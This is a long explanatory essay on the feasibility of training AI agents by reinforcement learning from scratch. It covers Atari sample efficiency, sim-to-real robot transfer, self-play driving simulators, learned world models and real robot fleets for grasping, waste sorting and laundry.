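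Using more computation to reduce the number of trials makes sense when trials are harder to get than computation, as they are for a robot. It makes less sense for an agent in a simulator that takes little computation to run, where playing longer may use less computation overall.

The two-hour test has also become less informative. Schwarzer and colleagues noted in 2023 that no agent had reached human level on all 26 games without using far more than two hours of play. They also tested BBF on 29 other Atari games, with unreliable controls that repeated the previous action a quarter of the time. The new games were harder, but BBF still roughly matched DQN with 500 times less experience, so its efficiency does not come only from being tuned for the usual 26.

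A more serious limitation is that the 26 games don't require advanced exploration or memory, as Feigenbaum and colleagues point out. The test leaves out games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must do many things correctly before scoring any points. These games resemble the 30-choice task, where the theory predicts that trial and error will be slow. The 500-fold improvement shows how much more an agent can learn from frequent rewards, but it gives little information about how to find rare ones.

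### Minecraft and a machine-made learning rule

DreamerV3 provides some evidence about longer tasks, because it learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. To reach a diamond, a player must gather wood, then stone, then iron, using each material to make the tool needed for the next. Most random sequences of actions come nowhere near a diamond. The agent received a reward for each new kind of item, so it could learn the early steps before it had ever seen a diamond. Defenders of learning by reward expect a rich environment to contain this kind of series of easier achievements, although here people had chosen which items to reward.

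DreamerV3's designers also built it to learn in new domains without having its settings adjusted. Researchers who move an algorithm from video games to robots, for example, normally have to spend a lot of effort and computation on this adjustment, according to *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the *Nature* paper that describes DreamerV3. Each trial run with different settings also uses experience, but published totals usually include only the final run.

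A better learning rule can also reduce the number of trials. People designed the rules that DQN, BBF and DreamerV3 use. In 2025, Junhyuk Oh, who has since joined Ineffable Intelligence, and his colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method in *Nature* that finds the rule automatically. A second network takes an agent's experience as input and outputs the targets for the agent's next update. Training then adjusts this network so that agents updated with its targets earn more reward.

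*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the paper, reports that a rule called Disco57 achieved an interquartile mean of 13.86 times the human score on Atari, beating earlier rules designed by people. The agents played for far more than two hours, so the result doesn't show that Disco57 is more efficient than BBF. The rule also worked on games outside the set used to find it, including the dungeon game NetHack. A second search, with more varied environments, found a stronger rule.

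Google DeepMind's project page *disco rl* (2025) explains that the new rule makes agents predict upcoming large rewards and how varied their own choices will soon be. The search for a rule takes a great deal of experience, but researchers only have to run it once, and later agents can use the result.

### A robot at a real joystick

All these results come from simulators that wait for the agent to decide. John Carmack, the programmer behind *Doom* and *Quake*, thinks AI researchers have become too comfortable with such turn-based simulations, according to Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025). His company, Keen Technologies, therefore built a robot that plays Atari on real hardware. A camera captures the screen, and small motors move an ordinary joystick. The game keeps running whether or not the agent has chosen an action.

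In Keen Technologies' *UpperBound 25 talk notes*, Carmack reports that older model-free algorithms coped fairly well with a delay between an action and its effect. Their scores fell quickly in Breakout, where the player has to hit a moving ball, and more slowly in Ms. Pac-Man. Many of the newer, more efficient algorithms failed badly because their models treat every action as taking effect immediately. If the agent pushes left while the paddle is still moving right from an earlier command, the model learns that pushing left moves the paddle right.

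Researchers can recover much of the performance by telling the algorithm how long the delay is. Carmack thinks this sidesteps the problem, because the agent should learn the delay for itself. Some of the sample-efficient algorithms were also orders of magnitude too slow to play in real time. An algorithm that needs only two hours of experience can still be useless on a robot if it takes too long to choose each action.

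To the team's surprise, the hardest part was reading the score from the screen. A simulator gives the agent its reward directly. Some real games hide the score for long periods, so the team dropped a few of them. It eventually built its own game device, which displays each reward as a machine-readable marker.

The team, which included Sutton, described the finished system and its results in *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026). The joystick responded about 165 milliseconds after a signal appeared on the screen, not counting the time a neural network needs to choose an action. This is similar to a person's reaction time. Since the agent chose an action about 15 times a second, it had usually made two more choices before the first one took effect. Its network received a summary of its recent actions along with the image, so it could account for commands that had not yet taken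 effect.

The agent started from scratch and learned six games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, in runs of five and a half hours. The team repeated each game four or five times, for a total of about 145 hours, and never had to step in. The agent improved at every game, but Javed and colleagues didn't compare its scores with a person's, so the results don't show whether it learned as fast as a person. Carmack had written in the slides for his 2025 talk, Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, that human-level performance looked feasible.

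The robot's learned skill was also narrow. After six hours of training, the policies played worse in all six games when the team moved them to a second robot of the same design. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept missing the ball by a little. In two of the games, the team let the agent keep learning on the second robot, and it improved.

These experiments are good evidence that an agent can learn a simple skill from scratch in hours of real time, without a billion trials. But Atari is a very forgiving physical task. The robot only has to press a button and push a stick in one of eight directions, and losing does no damage because the game simply resets.

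### How fast do people learn?

Many American states require learner drivers to practise for about 50 hours with an adult in the car. A 16-year-old learner has already been awake for about 90,000 hours, and in that time has learned how objects move and what pedestrians are likely to do, and has spent years watching other people drive. The 50 hours don't include any of this earlier learning, so comparing them with the millions of hours a driving agent might need makes the agent seem a slower learner than it is.

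Carmack makes a similar point about Atari. DQN's 200 million frames amount to more than a month of continuous play, while a graduate student learns a game in about an hour. But DQN starts with random parameters, so a newborn is the fairer comparison, and it would be impressive for a newborn to learn the same game in a month. Even this comparison is imperfect, because evolution has shaped the newborn's brain.

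Evolution's contribution is hard to measure. It took vastly more lifetimes than any training run, but it could pass on only what fits in the genome, which is less than a gigabyte. The genome can't contain detailed instructions for driving a car or playing Pong, but it could well provide eyes that pick out moving objects, a preference for exploring and a good learning rule.

Human learning is therefore strong evidence that a system with the right preparation can learn a new skill in a few dozen hours. It is weaker evidence that an agent with no preparation could do so, because no person has ever started without any. Any estimate of what reinforcement learning from scratch would cost has to include that preparation, and anyone who cites human learning speed as an argument against it should count childhood as part of the human's training time.

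### Does one skill make the next cheaper?

An agent could prepare once and use that preparation for many tasks, as people do. The two-hour Atari programs, EfficientZero and BBF, instead start from random parameters for each game, so learning Boxing doesn't help them learn Alien. At two hours per skill, learning 10,000 skills from scratch would take 20,000 hours of experience, which is quite feasible, but most useful skills are much harder than an Atari game.

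Current agents also suffer from catastrophic forgetting. Carmack says that when an agent learns a game, spends millions of steps on others and then returns to the first, it at first plays almost at random. It relearns the game faster than it originally learned it, so it hasn't forgotten everything. People, by contrast, keep much of a skill for years without practice.

Earlier training can even make a new task harder to learn. Carmack cites Gato, a DeepMind network that learned hundreds of tasks, and says that learning a new game was harder after training on others than from scratch. Gato learned mainly by imitating recordings of other agents, so this is only indirect evidence about learning by reward.

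Results are more encouraging when researchers train the agent to learn new tasks quickly. The review *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes this approach, called meta-reinforcement learning. The agent practises on a wide mixture of tasks and learns what to expect, since new tasks usually work in similar ways. For example, an agent that has played thousands of games in which touching some objects earns points and touching others loses them can test a few objects in a new game and soon work out which are which.

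DeepMind tried this on a large scale in 2023 with AdA, an agent trained on a vast range of generated tasks in XLand. The team reported that AdA could solve unfamiliar tasks after a few attempts, about as quickly as people. Its network's parameters stayed fixed during these attempts, because it had learned to adapt by using its memory of earlier ones. This is the best evidence so far that training on reward alone can greatly reduce the number of trials an agent needs for later tasks.

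Whether broad training is worthwhile depends on how many tasks follow. Suppose, with made-up figures, that it takes 10 billion episodes and reduces the training needed for each new task from a million episodes to 1,000. It would take about 10,000 tasks to save as many episodes as the broad training used. That would be far too much training for a company that only wants a robot to fold towels, but it might be worthwhile for a company trying to build general AI.

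The calculation assumes that the new tasks resemble the old ones closely enough for the agent to learn them in fewer attempts. AdA's tasks all took place in the same kind of simulated playground, with the same body and physics. No one has yet shown that an agent trained this way from scratch would also need fewer attempts to learn to cook a meal or keep a company's accounts.

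## Whether the world can be simulated well enough

The agents with the most training practised in games or simulated buildings, where a computer could supply billions of steps. An agent that has to cook or drive may need as much practice at those tasks. According to premise 4 of the objection, this practice must come from an accurate simulation of the world or from a huge number of robots.

Simulation is the more attractive source of experience because a computer can run thousands of copies of a simulated kitchen at once, each faster than real time. When the agent drops a cup, nothing breaks, and the program instantly puts it back on the table. The simulator also stores the exact position of every object, so a program can check whether the cup is upright, which a real robot has to judge from camera images. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse,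 Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that modern simulators run at between 300,000 and 20 million steps per second on one consumer graphics chip. For an agent that acts ten times a second, that is between eight hours and 23 days of experience for each second the simulator runs. This experience is useful only if the agent's skills still work outside the simulator.

### From a simulated hand to a real one

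Sim-to-real transfer means training a policy in a simulator and then using it in the real world. It is difficult because the agent adapts to the simulator's mistakes. If simulated cups are slightly less slippery than real ones, a robot will learn to grip too loosely and will drop real cups.

Measuring real cups helps, but their friction changes with water, grease and wear. Researchers therefore often vary friction, mass and appearance at random between episodes, a method known as domain randomisation. A robot that has practised on thousands of combinations cannot depend on one exact value, and researchers hope it will handle real conditions as it would another combination.

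Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand this way in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Training began in a single simulated setting based on measurements of the real hand. A program then chose one property, such as the cube's mass, set it to the edge of its current range and tested the policy there. The program widened the range if the policy did well and narrowed it if the policy did badly. By the end, gravity varied between 6 and 14 metres per second squared (the Earth's is 9.8), and the cube's mass between 36 and 158 grams.

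The team used only synthetic images to train a separate network to locate the cube in camera images. Without random changes in lighting, colour and camera position during training, the network's estimates of the cube's orientation were off by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in real images. With these changes, the errors were 7 degrees in simulation and 8 degrees in real images.

The policy also had a memory, so it could adapt to whichever cube it was holding. In simulation, the first flip of the cube in an attempt took about 5.6 seconds, and flips after some practice took about 4 seconds. When the team erased the memory halfway through, the hand slowed down again. Like DeepMind's agent AdA, the policy had learned to work out how its current world behaved without changing its parameters.

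The policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months. The team then gave the real hand ten attempts at a sequence of 43 moves, equivalent to solving a thoroughly scrambled cube. The hand completed the whole sequence twice and at least half of it six times. With so few attempts, its true success rate on the whole sequence could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

The hand also relied on a standard program to work out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to carry out the moves. Sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces. When cameras measured those angles instead, the hand got halfway in two of ten attempts and never finished. A policy trained only in simulation can therefore control a real and very complicated object, but in this case it learned only one skill, unreliably, from 13,000 years of simulated practice.

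### Waymo's real and simulated miles

Driving is the best-measured case, because the companies count both miles and crashes. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel and were adding about 50 million each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

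These are Waymo's own figures. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* also cites an outside source, the American car insurers' research institute, which found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the comparison is between new cars with expensive sensors and an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think it mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking.

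According to Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, Waymo reported 20 million real miles and 20 billion simulated ones in 2021, a ratio of one to a thousand. More recently, Waymo (2026) has said only that its simulated total is in the billions.

This record shows that a company can build a safe product by combining simulation with real driving. We can't tell from it how much the simulation contributed, because Waymo has never put a car on the road that learned from only one of the two.

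### Nine thousand years of traffic

Apple researchers Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used simulation without any human driving data in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. In their simulator, Gigaflow, up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians share a small town. The same neural network controls all of them, so this is self-play with many players. Gigaflow ran 38,400 of these worlds at once on eight chips. In under ten days, the agents covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving.

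Agents earned rewards for reaching a destination and staying in their lane, and penalties for collisions, running red lights and harsh braking. The program weighted these rewards and penalties differently for each agent, so some drove cautiously and others ran red lights. Agents could not see their neighbours' weights, so they had to learn to cope with unpredictable drivers.

After a billion steps, the agents could drive forward and avoid each other, but they could not reliably merge across several lanes. Learning to do so took about 100 billion steps, and learning to handle the hardest junctions took about a trillion. The billions of scenarios in premise 3 therefore look about right for learning to drive from scratch, at least with this training method.

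The team then tested the policy on three driving benchmarks, two of which use recordings of real streets. It beat the best specialised systems on all three without having trained on any of them. On the benchmark with Waymo's recordings, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios, and the team judged that only five of those collisions were both avoidable and the policy's fault.

The skill therefore transferred from one simulator to others, including some with real road layouts and imperfect data, but it has not been shown to transfer to a real car. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that they worked entirely in simulation and mostly left out perception. Gigaflow gives the policy the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, whereas a real car has to detect road users in camera images, including cyclists at dusk. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses this problem by training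 a policy on simulated images. It reports that the driving skill transfers to real-world images after a light adjustment to the perception system, but its evidence also comes from benchmarks.

Another group has found Gigaflow's results hard to match. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where the team hopes to use them. The policies did worse than Gigaflow on two of the same benchmarks. They ignored stop signs, collected reward improperly at traffic lights, and relied too much on other vehicles to give way.

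### Strange conventions

Self-play naturally produces drivers that rely on others to give way. Drivers have to coordinate, whereas a Go agent only has to win, and a winning position wins against anyone. If every car on the road is a copy of the same agent, a habit of squeezing through narrow gaps may work because the other copies expect it and brake in time. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) found that 100 billion steps of self-play alone did not prepare a policy for traffic controlled by a different program, though varying the rewards, as Gigaflow did, helps a good deal.

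Cornelisse and colleagues tried to fix this with a very small amount of human data. They first trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded human driving. They then trained a second network by self-play, with a reward of +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for hitting something or leaving the road. During self-play they also subtracted a penalty proportional to

Σ h ln(h / p)

where h is the probability the imitating network gives an action, p is the probability the new agent gives it, and the sum covers all the actions. Suppose the imitator would slow down at a junction with probability 0.8 and speed up with probability 0.2. An agent with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 gets a penalty of about 0.53, and one with 0.7 and 0.3 gets about 0.03. The agent can still depart from human habits, but only if this earns enough extra reward.

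The team tested the agents among recorded human drivers. The agent trained by self-play alone caused a collision in 2.1% of scenarios, while the agent that also used the 30 minutes of human data caused a collision in 0.7%. The rate was 1.6% for a system that learned mainly by imitation, from 52 days of recordings. The best agents had about 63 years of simulated practice, or roughly a million simulated hours for each hour of human data.

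The recorded drivers could not react to the agent, so this only approximated real traffic. The agent with human data also left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenarios instead of 0.6%. The simulator used real data beyond the 30 minutes, since the road layouts and every vehicle's starting position came from Waymo's recordings. Still, the experiment suggests that a little real data can correct a serious fault in a simulation.

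### Simulators learned from video

Engineers wrote the rules of Gigaflow and of the simulated hand. Nobody could write rules for every object in a kitchen, so some researchers train a network on video and use it as the simulator. Meta's V-JEPA 2, a world model of this general kind, predicts only a numerical summary of what comes next. The models below can also generate images of it.

An ordinary video model does not receive the agent's actions as input. Given a picture of a hand beside a cup, it may show the hand lifting the cup or moving away. A learned simulator also receives the action, so its training requires recordings that include what the player or robot did at each moment.

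Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates worlds that a user can explore. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) noted that its only actions were moving the camera and pressing one general "interact" button. They wrote that models of this type still had trouble with the exact physics of objects, which limited their use for training agents. Hafner and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, built Dreamer 4, a narrower but more precise model for the video game Minecraft.

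Dreamer 4 compresses each frame of video into a short list of numbers. To predict the next frame, it starts from random noise and removes the noise in four passes, using the recent frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. A version given the actions for only 100 of those hours got more than 80% of the benefit of having them all. This matters because the internet has plenty of video, but very little of it records actions.

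To test the model, a person played inside it and tried 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14, compared with five in an earlier model, Oasis. After the player had placed a few blocks in Oasis, large structures appeared that nobody had built.

Dreamer 4 can use only the last 9.6 seconds. The picture may stay sharp for much longer, but if a player walks away from a chest and returns after a minute, the model's input contains no record of what was in the chest. The items in the player's inventory also sometimes changed for no reason.

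The team then trained an agent inside the model. The agent first imitated the recorded players, then practised by reinforcement learning on sequences the model generated, without playing the real game. When tested in the real game, it made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of hour-long episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An experienced human needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond.

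These results show that an agent can improve by practising in a learned simulator, and that the improvement carries over to the real environment. They don't show that an agent can do without human data, because this one started from human play and followed a fixed series of prompts specifying which item to get next. Its predecessor, DreamerV3, needed neither human play nor prompts, but it practised in the real game, where mistakes do no harm. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every copy of DreamerV3 found diamonds within 100 million steps.

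Waymo announced its own learned simulator, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. It is built on Genie 3 and generates both camera images and readings from lidar, which measures distance with lasers. An engineer can take a recorded drive in which the car gave way and simulate what might have happened if it had kept going. Genie 3 was trained on a huge variety of video, so the simulator can also show things Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. A simulated tornado may look convincing but misrepresent how a car handles in one, and Waymo has no recordings to check it against. Waymo says longer scenes need more computation and are harder to keep stable, though a more efficient version of the model helps.

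### How errors add up

A learned simulator bases later predictions on earlier ones, so one mistake can make all the predictions after it wrong. If it gets each step right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it has a 37% chance of getting 100 steps right.

| Right at each step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 24,000 steps |
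|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 9% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% | 79% |

The last column is the number of actions in 20 minutes of Minecraft. A simulator would need about 99.997% accuracy on each action to get through all of them without an error in half of its runs.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because most errors are harmless. A cloud of the wrong shape makes no difference to a player looking for iron. It is too optimistic in another way, because an agent trained by reward will tend to find the errors that matter. If the model wrongly predicts that hitting a certain tree produces a diamond, the agent will learn to look for that tree.

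Hafner and colleagues added a little noise to the earlier frames in the model's input so that the model would learn to tolerate its own small mistakes. They began each imagined sequence from a real recorded moment and used a value function to estimate rewards beyond the sequence's end, so the sequences could be short. They also trained the model's predictions on an ordinary sample of human play, because a sample with extra successes would have made the model predict success too often.

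Errors in a world model matter less when an agent uses the model only to plan, as V-JEPA 2 does, because the agent observes the real scene again after every movement. Training a whole skill inside the model requires greater accuracy, because there are no real observations to correct the errors.

### What the simulator's builders have to know

In *Understanding AI*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that simulation cannot take an AI system far beyond human ability at most real tasks, mainly because building a realistic simulator requires the real-world data it was supposed to replace. Waymo could build a good one because it had tens of millions of miles of real driving to check it against. Lee gives rocket design as a harder case. Fuel sloshing in a tank can throw a rocket off course, but the simulated rocket will fly perfectly unless engineers already know to include the sloshing. If they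 know that, they can also simply build a better tank.

Lee thinks people are the hardest thing to simulate. A police officer directing traffic may wave a car through or stop it, and predicting which requires knowing what the officer has seen and decided. Business negotiations and wars depend almost entirely on such decisions. A government that wanted to train an AI to plan an invasion could not hold practice invasions to collect data, and it would not know its enemy's morale.

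Events since he wrote have partly contradicted him. He doubted that Waymo's software had become better than human drivers overall, and noted that it did not yet carry passengers on freeways. Its injury record now makes that doubt hard to maintain, at least in the cities it serves, and the company later opened a freeway service. But it paused that service in May 2026 to improve how its cars deal with construction sites, according to the news report *Data*. A power cut had also disrupted its cars in San Francisco in December 2025. TTNews reports that Waymo declined to say whether it had simulated mass power cuts, and that the company calls real driving experience irreplaceable. These cases resemble Lee's rocket, because a simulator can show a city without traffic lights only if somebody thinks to simulate one.

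Gigaflow is a better reply to Lee, because it produced a capable simulated driver without any recordings of human driving. Its designers did supply a good deal of knowledge, including the maps, the traffic rules and how vehicles move. Cornelisse and colleagues used 30 minutes of data, which suggests a weaker and more defensible version of Lee's claim, that a simulator needs some real data but the amount can be far smaller than the experience the simulator replaces. Lee accepts that a simulator only has to be good enough for skills learned in it to transfer, and cites the Rubik's cube hand. He expects this to become much harder as tasks become more complicated.

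Sutton and Javed raise a more general objection. They believe the world is too complex for any simulator, and they call this the big world hypothesis. A computer that simulates the world is only a small part of it, and the rest includes people and other machines that keep changing. An agent that stops learning when it leaves the simulator will therefore gradually become out of date.

OpenAI's robot hand provides some evidence for this. Before the Rubik's cube, the team trained the hand to turn a block, and the policy averaged 18.8 turns in a row. When the team ran the same policy on its later equipment, the average was 4.0. The Atari-playing robot's policies also did worse on a second robot of the same design, but that robot improved once it was allowed to keep learning. The hypothesis is therefore more an argument for continuing to learn in the real world than for avoiding simulators.

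### Where the simulation is exact

Lee notes that a program that wins at chess or Go on a computer has won the real game. The same is true of much of mathematics and programming, because a proof checker applies the same rules during and after training, and code that passes its tests in training will pass the same tests later. These tasks already have the accurate simulation that premise 4 requires.

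It covers only what a program can check. Whether a customer likes a piece of software, or whether a theorem is worth proving, depends on people.

### Testing a robot that can do many things

The robotics researcher Eric Jang used to oppose simulation. He spent three years on a project that trained robots almost entirely in the real world, where researchers don't have to create variety themselves. For example, they can buy a Rubik's cube and add it to the training, while building a simulated cube that turns properly may take weeks. The project succeeded, but working on it had changed his mind about simulation by 2021.

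The reason was testing. If a robot succeeds with probability p, the typical error in a success rate measured over N attempts is

√(p(1 − p) / N)

If a robot succeeds in half of 5,000 attempts, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, so its true success rate is probably within 1.4 points of the measured one. A team that improves its robot by a point at a time therefore needs thousands of attempts to notice each improvement. A cooking robot would need tests in many kitchens with many dishes, and a person might have to tidy up after each test. Jang concluded that the more general a robot becomes, the less practical it is to test it only in the real world.

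For this argument, the simulator only has to be good enough to compare robots, not to train them, but even comparisons can fail. In the block-turning task, OpenAI's team compared a policy trained with hand-chosen random variation to one trained for much longer with automatic variation. The two policies performed similarly in simulation, averaging 42.5 and 46.7 turns out of a possible 50, but on the real hand they averaged 2.7 and 32. Jang favours simulators built from real recordings, and expects researchers to combine them with other evidence.

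### An accurate world may still teach too little

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that an environment must also reward general skill, which better physics alone would not ensure. Training has produced programs that play chess, Go or StarCraft well but can do nothing else, although people once expected each game in turn to require something like general intelligence. Gigaflow's agent likewise learned only to get around in traffic, despite 9,500 years of experience.

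General intelligence might earn the highest score in an environment, but an agent that improves in small steps may settle for narrow tricks, as the kitchen robot does when it stops at 95 points. Ngo uses the term "hard paths hypothesis" for the view that most environments lead agents to settle this way.

Ngo argues that human evolution is weak evidence that a natural environment easily produces intelligence, because we could not have asked the question in a world where evolution had failed to produce it. Our ancestors may have needed a particular combination of large groups, long childhoods, speech and hands that could use tools. Some of these would be hard to reproduce in a simulation. Ngo points out that even the best video games don't let players handle objects nearly as freely as a person can.

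Ngo is unsure how common suitable environments are. Language models are some evidence against his worry, because training them to predict human text produced a wide range of skills that nobody had set as separate goals. But they give little support to using reward alone, since the breadth of their skills came from what people had written. A company that trains agents from scratch in simulation has to build that breadth into its simulated worlds, and it can't tell whether it has succeeded just by checking that objects such as cups fall correctly.

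## Whether robots can collect the experience

The other source of practice in premise 4 is a large number of robots. Real robots avoid a simulator's mistakes, but each one gains only one hour of experience per hour. They also wear out, break things and need people to look after them. Several teams have let groups of robots practise for months, and their records show how much experience a fleet can collect and how much skill it gains as a result.

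### Learning to pick things up

*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) describes a Google project in which between 6 and 14 robot arms made over 800,000 attempts to pick up household and office objects over two months. At first, the arms moved at random over a bin and closed their grippers, picking something up in 10% to 30% of attempts. The team trained a network on the results to predict whether a given movement, followed by closing the gripper, would succeed. An arm could then compare many possible movements and choose the most promising. The team retrained the network four times as the attempts accumulated.

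This came close to reinforcement learning from scratch, since nobody showed the arms how to grasp and the only feedback was success or failure. But the network learned to predict the result of going straight to a final position, not the value of each step along the way, so it couldn't learn that pushing an object aside might make it easier to grasp.

The trained arms failed in 20% of attempts on unfamiliar objects, compared with 69% for random movements and 35% for a hand-designed system. The failure rate fell steadily with more data. When an arm had to empty a bin, a network trained on the first eighth of the data failed in 47.5% of attempts, compared with 37% for a quarter of the data, 25% for half and 17.5% for all of it. Each doubling therefore removed roughly a quarter to a third of the failures. If every further doubling removed 30%, reaching a 1% failure rate would take about eight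 more doublings, or some 200 million grasps.

A better algorithm reduced failures much more than doubling the data again would have. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) used full reinforcement learning on 580,000 grasp attempts, which seven robot arms had made in about 800 robot-hours over four months. An arm earned a reward of 1 if it was holding an object up at the end, minus a small penalty for each step. The policy failed in 13% of attempts on unfamiliar objects. After training on 28,000 more attempts, made with its latest version, it failed in 4%. The 2016 method failed in 22% on the same test, although it had learned from more attempts.

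The new policy also learned behaviors that nobody had taught it. It knocked over a ketchup bottle to get a better grip, chased a ball that rolled away, and let go of a slipping object to grasp it again.

These arms could move more freely than those of 2016, so purely random movements would rarely have succeeded. The team therefore wrote a simple script that succeeded in 15% to 30% of attempts, and switched to the learned policy once its success rate reached 50%.

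### Sorting office waste

Herzog, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Deep RL at Scale*, trained a fleet of 23 wheeled robots to sort office waste. When office workers put an item in the wrong bin, the robots had to move it to the correct bin for recycling, compost or landfill. The team collected 9,527 robot-hours of training data over two years. Most of it came from "robot classrooms", where 20 robots made 540,000 attempts at 20 waste stations in four months. The robots made another 32,500 attempts in three working office buildings.

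The team gave the robots a good deal of help at the start because it thought learning the whole task from scratch in the real world might take an impractical amount of data. A script picked up objects in about 20% of attempts. A policy trained in simulation produced more successes, and a separate vision network, trained on 30,000 labelled images, marked each misplaced item and the bin it belonged in. The team also set a curriculum of 15 tasks, from picking up any object to sorting correctly.

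A policy trained only in simulation sorted 67% of the misplaced objects in a set of difficult test scenes, while the policy that also learned from all the real data sorted 84%. In the offices, the robots reduced the weight of misplaced waste by 53% and 52% in two periods when the pandemic kept many workers at home, and by 39% when the buildings were busier. The difficulty was the waste itself, such as packaging too large for the gripper or items wedged together in overfull bins. The change of location doesn't explain the lower figure, because the robots did equally well, at about 93%, when the team set up the same arrangement of waste in a classroom and in the offices.

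Nearly 10,000 robot-hours therefore produced a useful skill, but a narrow one that was still unreliable when the waste became more varied.

### Practice after imitation

Most of the data that companies now collect for general-purpose robots comes from people. In teleoperation, an operator steers a robot through a task while the system records the camera images and the position of every joint. The RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, lists teleoperation among the field's main sources of training data, along with internet data, simulation, video filmed from a person's point of view, and handheld grippers that people operate. Tesla and Figure have used human operators to teach their humanoid robots, and China has opened training centres for the same purpose.

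A policy trained on teleoperation recordings learns to copy the operator. This training needs no reward, and even a huge store of such recordings is not trial-and-error experience. The robot can hardly become faster or more careful than the operators it copies, and a small mistake can take it into a situation that the recordings never covered.

The American company Physical Intelligence has used practice to get past these limits. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy built on a Google model already trained on images and text. The researchers pretrained the policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations with many kinds of robot, then gave it further demonstrations of each task it was to perform. After that, the robots practised folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso.

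After each attempt, a person marks it as a success or a failure. Every step costs −1 and a failure costs a large extra penalty, so the value of a situation is roughly minus the number of steps still needed. The value function learns to predict this from the camera images. The program can then calculate the advantage of a recorded action:

A = rewards over the next few steps + V(later) − V(now)

Suppose the value function predicts that a half-folded shirt needs 100 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = +10, because the robot made 20 steps' worth of progress in ten. If the shirt had slipped and the prediction had risen to 110, the advantage would be −10 − 110 + 100 = −20. The program labels an action positive if its advantage is above a threshold chosen for the task, and negative otherwise. It trains the policy on all the actions and their labels,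 then prompts it for positive actions when the robot is in use. The policy can therefore learn from failed attempts without copying them.

For T-shirts and shorts, four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, with no human corrections. The success rate rose above 90% after one round, and after two the robots finished 50% more items per hour. Each attempt was limited to 200 seconds, so the attempts took at most about 33 robot-hours in total. Box assembly took 960 attempts per round, and people corrected the robot in 360 of those. Output fell at first but had doubled by the end of the second round. For espresso and a wider range of clothes, practice more than doubled output and roughly halved failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

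These are the company's own results, but they are good evidence that reward can make a pretrained robot faster and more reliable with very few trials. But like DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the policy had already learned most of what it needed from people. Amin and colleagues say it explores in a fairly simple way, relying on chance variation in its movements and on human corrections to find anything new. That works when the robot already behaves sensibly, but a robot starting from random movements would be very unlikely to fold a shirt and learn from the success.

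Across the four projects, robots needed more help to start learning harder tasks. Random movements were enough for simple grasps, but freer grasping required a script, and waste sorting required simulation and a curriculum as well. Training for laundry and coffee started from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations. These results give little reason to expect that a fleet of robots could learn complicated skills from reward alone.

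### Why a real trial takes so long

A real robot needs some way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. Levine and colleagues used two automatic checks. The first was whether the gripper had closed completely, which would mean it was empty. This check missed thin objects, so the robot also photographed the bin before and after dropping whatever it was holding, and compared the images.

Such checks are harder to design for more complicated tasks. In the waste project, people looked at images of every attempt and marked whether the robot had sorted the item. At five seconds each, labelling all 572,500 attempts would take about 800 hours. For π∗0.6, raters judged each attempt on several measures of quality.

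After each attempt, someone or something has to restore the scene. A bin of objects needs little resetting, because the robot can drop what it picked up and try again. Google's grasping robots could therefore work unattended at night and at weekends, although people brought them new objects every four hours during business hours. Laundry is harder to reset, because somebody has to unfold each shirt before the robot can practise on it again. Amin and colleagues still relied on people for resets, labels and corrections.

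Robots must also avoid damaging themselves and their surroundings. The waste-sorting robots could move their arms only within a box around the bins, and their controller halted a movement before any part except the fingers hit something. They also stopped if the force at the wrist exceeded 7 newtons, about the weight of a 700-gram object. Rules like these prevent accidents but also keep the robot from discovering anything that requires a harder push.

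Wear gradually makes the robots differ from each other. By the end of the 2016 project, the grippers' fingers had changed shape, some much more than others. This variation helped the network handle small differences between grippers, much as domain randomisation does in a simulator. The same network would probably not have worked on a very different robot, or on objects on a shelf, because it had trained only on flat surfaces with one type of arm.

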